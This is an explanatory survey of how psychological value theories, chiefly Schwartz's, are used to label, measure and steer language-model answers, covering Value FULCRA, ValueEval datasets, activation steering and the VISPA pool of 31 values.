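Mohammad Atari and colleagues tested the moral foundations in 25 populations in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023). The old questionnaire had treated fairness as one foundation, but they found that equality, the concern that people receive equal treatment and shares, was distinct from proportionality, the concern that people get what they have earned. If four flatmates win a prize mostly through one person's work, a model relying on "fairness" could support either an equal split or a larger share for that person. The relations among the foundations also varied between populations, so a foundation that was central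 in one place could be marginal in another.

Neither Schwartz's lists nor the moral foundations include honour as a separate entry. The psychologists Angela Leung and Dov Cohen (2011) distinguish cultures of dignity, honour and face by where a person's worth comes from. In a dignity culture, everyone is born with worth that nobody can take away. In an honour culture, people have to claim worth and others have to acknowledge it, so people are expected to answer insults. In a face culture, worth depends on filling one's place in a hierarchy properly, and people are expected to protect one another's standing as well as their own. Schwartz's nineteen values include face, but as a wish to guard one's own public image, so the duty to spare others embarrassment has to be classed under interpersonal conformity. Atari, Jesse Graham and Morteza Dehghani (2020) studied *qeirat* in Iran. It is a moral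 concern with guarding and protecting female relatives, partners, the wider family and the country, and loyalty and authority each cover part of it.

Filial piety, the respect and care that children owe their parents, has its own research tradition. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a 2026 review, identified it as a component of values in 13 articles, compared with 34 for Schwartz's theory and 10 for the moral foundations. Schwartz's original survey asks about honouring parents and elders but counts the answer towards conformity. The goal of conformity is restraint, whereas a daughter who nurses her father may be acting from gratitude.

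Researchers also look for gaps through lexical studies, which assume that people have words for whatever matters to them. They collect value words from a dictionary, ask people to rate them and see which ratings go together. Walter Renner did this with German words in Austria (2003) and found five broad groups: intellectualism, harmony, religiosity, materialism and conservatism. Schwartz's ten values have no separate entry for intellectualism or religiosity. He had dropped spirituality from his list and placed religious belief under tradition. Knoppen and Saris found that the portrait of a religious man fitted poorly there, since it correlated only weakly with the portrait of a man who keeps to customs and was partly linked to benevolence. The lack of an entry for intellectualism resembles the gap around art and knowledge that Hanel and colleagues noticed using a different method.

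Five groups from one language are much too coarse to replace Schwartz's list. The method also misses any value that the language has no single word for.

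## Placing model answers on Schwartz's ten values

The simplest way to build a pool of values is to take one theory's entire list and accept its gaps. *Value FULCRA* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023), from Microsoft Research Asia, does this with Schwartz's ten values and proposes that every answer from a language model can be placed on them.

Developers usually aimed to make models helpful, honest and harmless, and they turned "harmless" into a list of risks such as discrimination, insults and privacy violations. Yao and colleagues argue that such a list is an unclear goal, because it covers a limited number of situations and its entries can conflict. It also adapts badly, since it contains only risks that somebody has already noticed, often within one culture. And it doesn't explain why a model gave a harmful answer.

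In one of their later examples, a user's boss wants extra work at the weekend, and the model calls the user's willingness commendable and offers efficiency tips. None of the risk lists they examined had an entry for this problem, which they call workplace manipulation. The answer is easy to describe using Schwartz's values, as supporting achievement and opposing self-direction and security.

They chose Schwartz over the moral foundations, social value orientation and Hofstede's dimensions because his theory covers human values more generally.

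### From an answer to ten numbers

The first dataset contained 5,000 answers to 2,500 questions, most of which were meant to provoke harmful output. Such questions rarely touch on pleasure or excitement, so for the published version of *Value FULCRA*, Yao, Yi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 6,000 more questions, such as whether someone should take a well-paid job with long hours or a lower-paid one with more free time. The dataset grew to about 20,000 answers to 16,000 questions.

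Each answer is first labeled against specific items in Schwartz's surveys, which are easier to judge than the ten broad values. An item gets −1 if the answer opposes it, 0 if there is no clear connection, and +1 if the answer supports it. These labels are then combined into one number per value.

Suppose a parent asks how to put a tracker on a daughter's phone, and a model explains how to install a tracking app. The answer opposes three self-direction items (being independent, having freedom of action and having privacy) because it helps the parent watch and restrict the daughter. It supports family security, which is a security item. The vector is (−1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), in the order self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, tradition, conformity, benevolence, universalism.

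That is a reasonable summary, but it doesn't record whose independence is at stake. An answer that told the parent to ignore other people's opinions and install the app would support the parent's independence and oppose the daughter's, but it would get only one number for self-direction.

GPT-4 labelled each answer five times with different prompts, and a majority vote decided the label. When the five labellings differed too much from the vote, three annotators with at least a master's degree in psychology corrected the label. In a check of 200 answers, all three annotators accepted more than 85 per cent of GPT-4's labels where the five labellings had largely agreed, and 75 per cent where they had not. The annotators could see GPT-4's labels while reviewing them, which probably made agreement more likely.

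Yao and colleagues then trained a smaller language model, the evaluator, to predict the numbers for new answers. It was right 87.0 per cent of the time. Accuracy reached about 96 per cent for stimulation and hedonism, but adversarial questions seldom involve those values, so guessing 0 is usually right. Accuracy was lower for security (77.5 per cent) and benevolence (71.1 per cent), which matter more for safety.

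### Training toward a target vector

The alignment method, BaseAlign, uses the evaluator to compute rewards for reinforcement learning. A developer writes the desired position as a target vector. The model answers a prompt, the evaluator places the answer among the ten values, and the reward is the negative of its distance from the target. Training then pushes the model toward answers closer to the target.

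For harmlessness, Yao and colleagues set the target to 1 for achievement, security, conformity, benevolence and universalism, and to 0 for the other values. Their dataset has two answers to a question about what hitmen cost. One warns that hiring a hitman is illegal and offers help, which supports conformity, security and benevolence. The other quotes prices, which supports achievement and opposes conformity and security. An answer's reward is its negative Hamming distance from the target, which is the number of values on which the two differ, with a minus sign. The warning differs on achievement and universalism, so its reward is −2. The price list differs on four values, so its reward is −4.

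In the dataset, a price list for murder is labeled as supporting achievement because the model completed its task. Schwartz used the term to mean a person's success by the standards of their society. His theory has no value for doing what a user asks, so the dataset uses achievement more broadly to cover it.

The tests used Alpaca-7B, a small open model. BaseAlign made its answers more harmless than ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback did using labels for the same answers, and it reduced helpfulness less. It roughly matched the ordinary method when that method had five times as much data. GPT-4 and human judges also compared samples of the answers, so this result doesn't depend only on the evaluator.

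The evidence for adaptability is weaker. After training toward a security target, the model's distance from that target fell from 1.001 to 0.512, but for a benevolence target it fell only from 0.832 to 0.794. With targets for the United Kingdom, France and the Netherlands, the distance fell by between a quarter and a third. The evaluator that supplied the reward also measured these distances, so they show that the training worked by that evaluator's measure. They don't show whether French people, for example, would recognise the answers as theirs.

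The country targets are average responses to the European Social Survey's 21 portraits. Using the same questionnaire, Davidov and colleagues could separate only seven values and found national averages hard to compare. A single average for France also hides disagreement among the French, just as ordinary preference training hides disagreement among raters. A developer who wants several perspectives can reuse the evaluator but has to retrain the model for each target.

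### Values that models mix up

A pool of ten values is of little use to a model that can't distinguish between them. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this on 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each value. One of the self-direction texts, for example, is about the need for people to study and gain knowledge independently. The models were given only the names of the ten values and had to rank the three that best fitted each text.

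Across the 20 model runs in the main analysis, the model's first choice was right for 68.3 per cent of the texts, and one of its three choices was right for 89.2 per cent. In 50.9 per cent of the errors, the model chose a value next to the right one on Schwartz's circle, compared with the 24.4 per cent expected if each model had assigned its usual wrong labels at random. Eight mix-ups between values recurred across models, and several went mostly in one direction.

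| Value in the text | Value chosen instead | How often | How often in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

The first of these errors can make a demand for equal access for everyone look like a story about charity. Combining many texts doesn't cancel errors that all go in the same direction. The models' combined profile overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.0.

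Some of the difficulty comes from the categories. Two people with definitions and examples chose the same value for only 62.4 per cent of the texts. Universalism with benevolence and tradition with conformity are also two of the three pairs that the European survey could not separate. But models differ widely. Gemma-4-26B got 85.9 per cent right, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80 per cent of the universalism texts as benevolence. Definitions might have helped both models, and BaseAlign's evaluator does receive them. A developer would still have to check the particular model, since Chetvergov and colleagues found that models from the same family made hardly more similar errors than models from different families.

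### When one value moves

Schwartz's theory also predicts that if a developer strengthens one value in a model, its neighbours on the circle will rise and its opposites will fall.

In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern inside models. For each of 20 values (Schwartz's nineteen plus objectivity), they extracted a value direction, which is a direction in a model's internal activations associated with expressing that value. Pushing the activations along this direction steers the model toward the value. They then checked whether values close together on the circle had similar directions.

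The answer depended on how they found the directions. On Qwen3.5-9B, methods that compare the model's activations for contrasting answers gave rank correlations with the circle between 0.27 and 0.51, where 1 would mean the pairs came in exactly the predicted order. Methods that search for whatever direction produces the desired answer gave 0.03 to 0.12. Both kinds steered the chosen value about equally well, but only the first reliably raised compatible values and lowered opposing ones. The best correlation fell to 0.33 in the version of the model trained to follow instructions, the kind people actually use. So the model's values follow the circle only weakly, and a developer can steer one value without shifting the others as the circle predicts.

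Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, measured side effects in models' judgements instead. They generated 264 everyday scenes set in 12 countries. For each scene, they generated one action expressing and one suppressing each of 56 specific values, for a total of 29,568 cases. Four models judged the actions before and after a prompt meant to strengthen security or weaken power, hedonism or stimulation. The "tax" is the degree to which values shift together, calculated by correlating the shifts in each pair of values across cases and combining the correlations into one score.

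Interventions that moved the target value by similar amounts could have different scores, and a developer who checks only the target would miss the difference. Conformity, tradition and security were repeatedly among the values most entangled with others. Chen and Shen think this reflects Schwartz's circle, because those three values are neighbours on it. That interpretation seems too strong, since many of the strongest links joined values far apart on the circle.

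The links were also weak on average, with scores from 0.09 to 0.15 in the main prompting tests. Scores that low are possible only if the calculation leaves out each value's perfect correlation with itself. In that case, a score of 0.12 corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.04 between two values.

Individual answers could still change a lot. In one scene, families queue at a crowded health fair. The model at first helped guide them to services and offered to watch their children. After a prompt to suppress power, it let them manage on their own. Chen and Shen picked this case because the change was large, but it shows that a model told not to dominate people can also stop helping them.

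Training was no more dependable than prompting. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B to strengthen security lowered its average security score, both with example answers and with pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Setting a level for a value in a target vector doesn't guarantee that the model's score will move in that direction.

### Models and people in one space

Models can be compared with human populations by scoring both on the same ten values. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do LLMs Have Values?* for 106 models and about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. They marked each of 242 survey questions as counting for, counting against or having no bearing on each value. Every model answered each question under each of 625 invented backgrounds, which varied economic conditions, social norms, risk and hierarchy. This took about 150,000 queries per model.

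The models clustered tightly at the edge of the human range. The mean distance from the human average was 0.98 for the listed closed models and 0.75 for the open ones, compared with a typical distance of 0.53 between people. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less in their answers than the population of any country did. If that is right, a developer can't expect a model to supply the range of human perspectives unprompted, which is a good argument for giving it a list of values.

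The models' exact positions are less certain, because the survey was not designed to measure Schwartz's values. Zhang and colleagues rank power second for humanity as a whole. Surveys built around the ten values usually rank it last, as Wu and Piper (2026) note in *Lessons Without Borders?*, and it comes last in all three national averages that BaseAlign used. The conversion from survey questions to values is probably flawed. The narrow spread is also less surprising because it comes from one model answering repeatedly rather than from a population, but the tight clustering of different models is harder to dismiss.

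Zhang and colleagues add that a scale designed for humans may miss values specific to models. Because of this concern, other researchers have derived taxonomies from text that models generate.

### What one theory gains and what it leaves out

The best argument for using Schwartz's list alone is that psychologists have tested it far more thoroughly than a developer could test a new one. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) also cites evidence that the values predict behaviour. Schwartz's theory specifies which values conflict, and using one list avoids the duplicates a second would add. Neighbouring values still overlap, but the developer knows which ones. Existing questionnaires can also turn a person's priorities into a target vector.

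These advantages depend on every project defining the ten values the same way, but in practice the definitions differ. Yao and colleagues left out meaning in life, self-respect and inner harmony because none of them belonged clearly to one value. Chen and Shen kept all three and placed them under benevolence, achievement and universalism. Humility counts toward conformity in *Value FULCRA* and toward tradition in *Value Alignment Tax*. An answer that praises humility would therefore get a different vector from each project, although both claim to use the same theory.

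The omissions from Schwartz's ten values matter more for a pool of values than for a questionnaire. A retiree who asks a chatbot whether to go back to work may be asking what would give their life meaning. *Value FULCRA* has no label for that, so an answer could only be labelled as achievement, security or another nearby value.

Wu and Piper found signs of a wider gap when they asked readers in 14 language groups to write the moral of short novel summaries. GPT-4o assigned none of the ten values to 35.9 per cent of the 588 human morals, compared with 2.6 per cent of those written by models. When Gemini did the labelling, the figures were 4.8 and 0.1 per cent. One reader's moral for a Korean story, "Fate takes strange paths", is an example of one that is hard to place.

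The two labellers disagree too much for either figure to be quoted as the size of the gap. Wu and Piper had also replaced about 12 per cent of the human morals because they resembled AI output, which may have removed some of the more conventional ones. But both labellers matched model-written morals to the ten values more often than human-written ones. The answers in *Value FULCRA* all come from models, so the ten values may look more complete on its data than they would for the people the models are meant to represent.

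The ten values also cannot express an obligation. If the parent with the tracking app had promised the daughter not to spy on her, the vector could record that the answer opposes honesty or loyalty, both under benevolence, but not that the parent owes her anything. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* widens coverage by adding to Schwartz's circle the moral foundations and Morality-as-Cooperation, a theory of the problems people solve by cooperating.

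## Merging value lists by hand

A developer who finds ten values too few can combine several lists, but must then decide which entries mean the same thing, which to keep and where each belongs. Two teams made these decisions by reading the lists and using their own judgement. They drew on some of the same inventories, but one finished with sixteen values and the other with fifty-four.

### Sixteen values from twelve inventories

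*Developing a Meta-Inventory of Human Values* (Cheng and Fleischmann, 2010) compares twelve inventories of values. Cheng and Fleischmann wanted a list short enough for content analysis, in which readers mark the values that a speech or testimony expresses. The twelve included Rokeach's and Schwartz's lists, the Life Values Inventory, and lists written for managers, consumer researchers and technology designers.

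The merged list draws only on inventories that name precise values, so it leaves out Hofstede's dimensions and the World Values Survey's two axes as too general. A reader can tell whether a speech appeals to honesty but would struggle to place it on the survey's axis from survival to self-expression.

They removed entries that were not values, such as "employees" and "customers" from a questionnaire for managers. They grouped entries with similar meanings under one name, so "freedom" covered autonomy, independence, liberalism and choosing one's own goals. This produced 48 concepts, and they kept the ones that appeared in at least five of the twelve inventories.

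| Inventories containing the value | Values kept |
|---|---|
| 9 | Freedom, helpfulness |
| 8 | Accomplishment, honesty, self-respect |
| 6 | Broad-mindedness, creativity, equality, intelligence, responsibility, social order, wealth |
| 5 | Competence, justice, security, spirituality |

A person merging value lists can compare definitions as well as names. "Organisational responsibility", from a study of managers' moral standards, sounds like a kind of responsibility, but the study defined it as reducing waste and increasing efficiency. Cheng and Fleischmann therefore counted it towards competence. A program comparing only the names might well have missed this match. Without it, competence would have appeared in only four inventories and been left off the merged list.

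Other groupings are harder to defend. Rokeach's salvation falls under helpfulness, Schwartz's meaning in life under accomplishment, and informed consent under honesty. Few religious people would recognise salvation as a form of helpfulness, and readers who see only the final list of sixteen values can't tell that salvation is included.

The five-inventory rule is also biased, because it selects values by how often researchers listed them, not by how many people hold them. Six of the twelve inventories are about work or management, where pleasure and tradition seldom come up. The inventories also aren't independent, because the consumer list drew on Rokeach's. The rule removed pleasure, health, loyalty, humility, obedience, respect for tradition and privacy, among others. In Schwartz's terms, it removed hedonism and most of tradition and conformity. If a man asks whether to keep up his late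 father's mourning customs, an answer based only on these sixteen values could appeal to freedom or spirituality, but not to respect for the custom itself.

Cheng and Fleischmann said their list removed the redundancy of earlier ones, but they had not yet tested this. The list still includes both equality and justice, and both competence and accomplishment. They proposed labeling real texts with the list and then combining any values that annotators kept confusing.

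### Fifty-four values for arguments

Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments*, wanted software to recognise the often unstated values behind an argument. They rejected the list of sixteen because they judged it strictly coarser than Schwartz's refined theory. Its single entry for security, for instance, covers both a safe family and a safe country. "Strictly" is a slight overstatement, because the list of sixteen includes self-respect, which appeared in eight of the twelve inventories but has no entry in the list of fifty-four.

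"Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments" keeps 45 specific values from Schwartz's survey. It adds nine that were missing, found by comparing Schwartz's theory with Rokeach's list, the Life Values Inventory and the World Values Survey on a sample of arguments. The World Values Survey was usable here because the paper takes individual values from it instead of its two axes.

| Added value | Category | Share of US arguments |
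|---|---|---|
| Have privacy | Self-direction: action | 1.9% |
| Be intellectual | Achievement | 6.5% |
| Be courageous | Achievement | 0.9% |
| Have a comfortable life | Security: personal | 19.9% |
| Be behaving properly | Conformity: rules | 14.7% |
| Have the own family secured | Benevolence: caring | 8.3% |
| Be loving | Benevolence: caring | 5.4% |
| Be logical | Universalism: objectivity | 8.2% |
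| Have an objective view | Universalism: objectivity | 12.6% |

Some of these additions clearly improved coverage. For example, a comfortable life was the third most common value in the American arguments, behind being just and having a stable society. Family security was not entirely new, because Schwartz's older survey already listed it under security. *Value FULCRA* also puts it there, so concern for a daughter's safety counts as security in that project but as benevolence in the other.

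Kiesel and colleagues could relate seven of the nine to the universal needs from which Schwartz derived his values. The other two, being logical and having an objective view, did not fit, so they created a twentieth category, "universalism: objectivity". They placed it between tolerance, which concerns other people, and self-direction of thought, which concerns thinking freely. The placement is sensible, but they chose it by reasoning, without surveying people to find out whether those who prize logic also tend to prize tolerance. Schwartz tested the rest of the circle with such surveys.

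A merged list can give a value only one place even when people hold it for several reasons, as happened with privacy. Privacy appears in the Life Values Inventory, but Cheng and Fleischmann found it in only two of their twelve inventories and dropped it. Kiesel and colleagues added it, worded as "have privacy" to fit sentences such as "it is good to have privacy". They put it beside independence and freedom of action, in the part of the circle that Schwartz calls openness to change, opposite security. But one Chinese argument in their data defends privacy because fraudsters use leaked personal information to win people's trust. Its labels are privacy, a stable society and being compliant. When the fine labels are converted to categories, privacy becomes self-direction, although the speaker is worried about crime.

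Annotators could also suggest missing values and sent in 48 descriptions, including "be humane", "be fair" and "be modern". Kiesel and colleagues decided that existing values, alone or in combination, already covered most of them, and that it would be better to extend the descriptions than to add entries. That people who had worked through so many arguments found few real gaps is encouraging. However, the same researchers built the list and judged the suggestions, and all the annotators lived in the United States. Folding a suggestion into an existing value can also blur a distinction. "Be fair" might mean "have equality" or "be just", and those two can lead to different answers.

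The list still has gaps that nobody's suggestion closed, such as meaning in life.

### How reliably people and software apply the labels

The dataset has 5,270 arguments: 5,020 from an American collection, 100 each from a Chinese and an Indian website, and 50 from a pan-African news platform. Three crowdworkers labelled each argument for all 54 values. They imagined asking the speaker "Why is that good?" and judged whether the reply might be, for example, "Because it is good to have privacy". An argument took them 2 minutes and 40 seconds on average, or about three seconds per value.

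Agreement between annotators averaged 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Kiesel and colleagues attributed most of the disagreement to the difficulty of handling 54 values at once, and noticed that annotators sometimes confused values even though they had descriptions of them.

*The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2024) enlarged the collection to 9,324 arguments and raised the share from outside the United States from 5 to 20 per cent. Agreement was 0.41 this time.

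Both teams trained software on the labels and measured it by F1, which combines precision (the share of assigned labels that are right) with recall (the share of right labels that the software finds). They averaged F1 over the labels, so rare values count as much as common ones. As a baseline, they calculated the score for assigning every label to every argument. In the table, BERT is a small, older language model, and Llama-2 is a larger one from 2023.

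| Labels | BERT, 2022 data | Every label, 2022 data | Trained Llama-2, enlarged data | Every label, enlarged data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 values | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 20 categories | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| 4 broad groups | 0.71 | 0.75 | – | – |

The software seems to do much better with coarser labels, but so does the baseline. Suppose a broad group applies to 60 per cent of arguments. Assigning it every time, as the baseline does, finds all the cases and is right 60 per cent of the time, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.6 × 1 / (0.6 + 1) = 0.75. BERT did worse than that on the four groups. Llama-2 beat the baseline by nearly the same margin with 54 values (0.25) as with 20 categories (0.27). Much of the apparent advantage of a coarse list comes from broad labels being true more often.

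Scores also fell on unfamiliar writing. For the 20 categories, the trained Llama-2's score dropped from 0.53 to 0.35 on the Nahj al-Balagha, a collection of Islamic religious texts, and to 0.28 on editorials from *The New York Times*. Distance from American culture can't be the whole explanation, because the score fell further on an American newspaper. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues also warn that their Western annotators may have misread the values in texts from other cultures, so some of the software's errors on those texts may be errors in the labels.

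The enlarged dataset became the basis of ValueEval, a public competition. Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2023) report in *SemEval-2023 Task 4* that 39 teams entered and that the best F1 for protecting nature was 0.87. No team got above 0.39 for stimulation, hedonism, face or humility. Arguments about nature tend to mention it, but people can express a wish to save face in almost any wording. The four low-scoring categories were also uncommon in the data, so the software had few training examples.

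### Detection in 2026

A later version of the competition uses single sentences from news articles and political manifestos. It labels them with Schwartz's nineteen values and leaves out objectivity as a category. This task is harder. About half the sentences express no value, and the values range in frequency from 0.24 per cent for humility to 8.6 per cent for societal security.

In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) tested several systems on these sentences. The best was a small model trained on the task and given the surrounding document and some notes on what the values mean. It had an F1 of 0.314, while the best large language model without such training reached 0.241. The lower figure is weak evidence of what current models can do, because the three language models tested dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no worked examples to follow. Yeste and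 Rosso call these scores a floor.

The notes are the more useful result for someone building a pool. They included definitions and contrasts, such as the difference between caring for people close to you and concern for everyone. Adding the two notes closest to the text improved every model's score by 0.013 to 0.030. When Yeste and Rosso gave one of the language models two random notes instead, most of the gain disappeared. That model's prompt already had one-line definitions of all nineteen values, so the gain came from a reminder of the particular distinction at stake.

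In *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) tried using the hierarchy on the same sentences, first detecting the broad group and then looking only at the values inside it. This filtering did not reliably improve the fine labels and sometimes made them worse. Their models detected broad groups with F1 scores from 0.42 to 0.58, compared with roughly 0.24 to 0.35 for the fine values, but a model that misses the broad group can no longer find any value within it.

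Schwartz's circle of values is more helpful as a loose guide. *Beyond Independent Labels* describes a method that chooses all of a sentence's labels together, with a small bonus for neighbouring values and a small penalty for opposing ones. The chosen labels fitted the circle better, which did not happen with a randomly shuffled circle. F1 stayed about the same, so the labels became more consistent with Schwartz's theory but not more accurate.

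Chetvergov and colleagues found a much higher accuracy of 68.3 per cent with ten values, but their texts were much easier to classify. They had two models label 43,165 Russian texts, kept the roughly one third on which the models agreed, and then took the 100 highest-scoring texts for each value. Every text therefore had exactly one reference label, and the test never required judging whether a text expressed a value at all.

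### When readers see different values

Low scores may also mean that there is no single right answer, though people usually blame the software. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values?*, asked 1,079 Americans to rate how strongly social media posts expressed each of Schwartz's nineteen values, from 0 to 6. Each person rated 30 of the 5,211 posts, after a short training and a test on the values.

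Even so, two people's ratings of the same post had an average rank correlation of only 0.201, where 1 would mean they ranked the values in the same order. Epstein and colleagues caution that this measure is severe. Most values get a zero for most posts, so changing one rating by a point can reorder the whole list. They recommend using the figures only for comparison.

| Compared with one person's ratings | Average rank correlation |
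|---|---|
| GPT-4o without training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on posts with high agreement | 0.294 |
| A model adjusted to that person | 0.334 |

The adjusted model used each person's answers to 25 extra questions, chosen because people disagreed about them most. It predicted a person's ratings better than the group average did, so carelessness alone can't explain the disagreement. People also seem to read their own priorities into posts. For eight of the nineteen values, including achievement and both kinds of security, how strongly a person held the value helped predict whether they would see it in a post.

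One of the posts says that not all disabilities are visible. Everyone who rated it saw concern for all people in it and nobody saw tradition, but they split over humility, with some taking the post as a reminder to be humble about judging others. Across all the posts, people disagreed most about humility, caring and dependability, and least about personal security, dominance and resources. They may have agreed on those last three partly because few posts touched on them, so nearly everyone rated them zero.

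Most datasets set the final label by some form of combined vote. For a post like this one, that would discard the judgments of either the readers who saw humility or those who didn't. Proponents of pluralistic alignment object to the same kind of averaging of preferences, so a developer who trains a value selector on such labels may reintroduce the problem at an earlier stage.

### Choosing how fine the list should be

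A coarse list loses distinctions that people care about. With a single entry for security, a model can't separate a woman's fear of burglary from her fear of social unrest. A fine list keeps them separate, but annotators and models can't reliably make so many distinctions. It also brings back overlap between entries. Among the fifty-four, "be just" overlaps with "have equality", and "be protecting the environment" overlaps with "have harmony with nature".

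Agreement between annotators depends on the texts and the question as well as the length of the value list. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), two annotators marked which of Schwartz's ten values a text contained and reached 0.75 on Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance. Chetvergov and colleagues also used ten values, but their annotators reached only 0.58 when they had to choose one main value per text. No study here had the same people label the same texts with both a short list and a long one, so it is unclear whether shorter lists by themselves produce better agreement.

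Researchers often label finely and group the labels afterwards. In *Taking a SEAT* (2025), annotators used all 54 values, which the researchers then combined into the 20 categories to keep the analysis manageable. This order makes sense because researchers can merge fine labels later but would have to reread the texts to split a coarse one. Grouping also removes some errors. If one annotator chooses "be just" and another "have equality", both labels become "universalism: concern" and the disagreement disappears. Grouping doesn't help when the two choices belong to different categories, such as care for a neighbour and concern for everyone. Mixing up those two is also one of the most common confusions for models.

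## A pool of 31 values drawn from five sources

Cheng and Fleischmann derived their sixteen values, and Kiesel and colleagues their fifty-four, by comparing inventories entry by entry and merging similar ones. For VISPA, Zheng and colleagues skipped the merging step and simply pooled entries from five groups of sources. When a query arrives, VISPA picks a few relevant values, a language model writes a short comment from the perspective of each, and another model turns the comments into an answer.

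| Group | Entries | What the entries are |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's basic values (10) | Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence, universalism | Priorities of persons |
| Cultural dimensions (6) | Power distance, uncertainty avoidance, individualism, masculinity, long-term orientation, indulgence | Differences between countries |
| Moral theories (7) | Commonsense morality, deontology, utilitarianism, justice, virtue ethics, Ubuntu, Confucianism | Mostly ways of judging right and wrong |
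| AI safety (4) | Fairness, truthfulness, toxicity, harmfulness | Qualities and faults of a model's output |
| Non-WEIRD constructs (4) | Face, karma, honour, spirituality | Norms and beliefs |

Deontology judges acts by duties and rules, utilitarianism by how much well-being they produce, and virtue ethics by the character they express. Ubuntu is a southern African ethic in which people become fully human through their relations with others. Karma is the belief that good and bad deeds come back to whoever did them.

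Zheng and colleagues mostly justify the pool as a whole. They argue that a model that has to represent conflicting views needs to draw on more than one tradition, and that a single framework or a few fixed communities would erase differences that matter. Schwartz's values cover psychology, Hofstede's dimensions cover culture, the moral theories cover ethics, and the safety concepts cover the concerns of AI developers. The non-WEIRD constructs were included because earlier systems under-represented such traditions. Zheng and colleagues give much less attention to why they chose these four constructs or these seven theories.

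The works Zheng and colleagues cite support some entries better than others. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, had already found value directions for exactly the ten Schwartz values, and VISPA uses their method. For the moral theories and safety concepts, Zheng and colleagues cite Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), who studied seven concepts in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*: all four safety entries but only three of the moral theories (commonsense morality, deontology and utilitarianism). For the non-WEIRD group, they cite, among other works, a survey by Karin Frey and colleagues (2021) of honour, face and dignity norms among North American adolescents. Of these three, the pool leaves out dignity.

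### Texts that differ only in their stance

To find a value direction inside a model, a developer needs texts that express the value and texts that don't. The two sets can easily differ in topic as well. Jin and colleagues asked GPT-4o for 100 sentences that promote security and, separately, for 100 that resist it. The first set was full of words like "online", "digital" and "financial", and the second of words like "social" and "policies". The sets shared only three of their 25 most frequent words. A classifier could tell such sets apart by topic, and would learn to recognise computer security more than the value Schwartz described.

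To address this, GPT-4o writes the texts in pairs. It first writes a text in which someone acts on the value, then rewrites it so that the same person in the same scene does the opposite, changing as little else as possible. A pair for benevolence might read "When my neighbour broke her leg, I did her shopping" and "When my neighbour broke her leg, I left the shopping to her". The instructions also require the second text to justify what the person does, because otherwise the classifier might learn to detect approval instead of benevolence.

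Each value has 100 pairs of texts, written in the first or third person and as statements or questions. For security, the number of frequent words shared by both sides rose from 3 to 17. Three people checked 200 of the texts and judged that 95 to 99 per cent fitted the intended value or its opposite.

The remedy may be incomplete. Jin and colleagues checked which words the finished security direction makes a model more likely to produce, and the top ten included "Installing" and "awareness", which still sound like computer advice. This is weak evidence, because the list comes from a late layer of the model, where they advise against steering.

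Zheng and colleagues use the same kind of pairs for all 31 entries.

### From pairs to a steered answer

At each layer, a language model represents every piece of a text as a list of numbers, called activations. The developer runs both texts of each pair through the model and records these numbers. A small classifier then learns a weight for each number. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a confidence between 0 and 1 that the text expresses the value. There are as many weights as activations, so the weights also describe the direction in which the classifier's confidence rises fastest. The value direction is this list of weights scaled to a length of 1.

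Steering adds some of that direction to the activations while the model writes:

new activations = old activations + strength × value direction

Too little strength has no effect, and too much garbles the text. In the version that Jin and colleagues developed, the developer sets a confidence threshold, and the strength is the smallest amount that raises the classifier's confidence to it. Suppose the threshold is 0.9, which corresponds to a score of about 2.2. If the text so far has a score of −1 (a confidence of 0.27), the score has to rise by 3.2. If the list of weights has a length of 2, each step of 1 along the direction adds 2 to the score, so the strength is 3.2 / 2 = 1.6. When the confidence is already above 0.9, the strength is 0.

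Jin and colleagues steer only in layers where the classifier separates the pairs with an accuracy above 0.9, and they leave out the last five layers because steering there made the language less fluent. Zheng and colleagues also tried two simpler methods that apply a fixed strength. For the classifier method, they reused existing thresholds for the ten Schwartz values and tuned new ones for the other 21 entries.

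The threshold measures the classifier's confidence, which may not match what a reader sees in the text. For Schwartz's ten values, there is good evidence that readers do recognise the intended value. Jin and colleagues had three people judge how Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open model, answered 100 dilemmas. The judges found the intended value in 79 to 87 per cent of the steered answers, compared with 30 to 43 per cent when the model was only prompted to hold that value. The human evaluation of VISPA compared finished answers, which combine several values, so it did not test whether readers recognise each of the other 21 values.

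### Adding a thirty-second value

Values can be added to the pool without changing the language model's weights, because each value has its own pairs, classifier and direction. BaseAlign, the method in *Value FULCRA*, required retraining the model for each new target.

To add filial piety, for example, a developer would write a description that the selection step can match to queries, then have a model generate about 100 pairs. In one pair, a daughter whose father falls ill either moves home to nurse him or stays where she is and pays for a nurse. The developer would have people check a sample of the pairs, run the pairs through the model, and train a classifier for each layer. She would then keep the layers where the classifier works and tune the threshold on some test questions.

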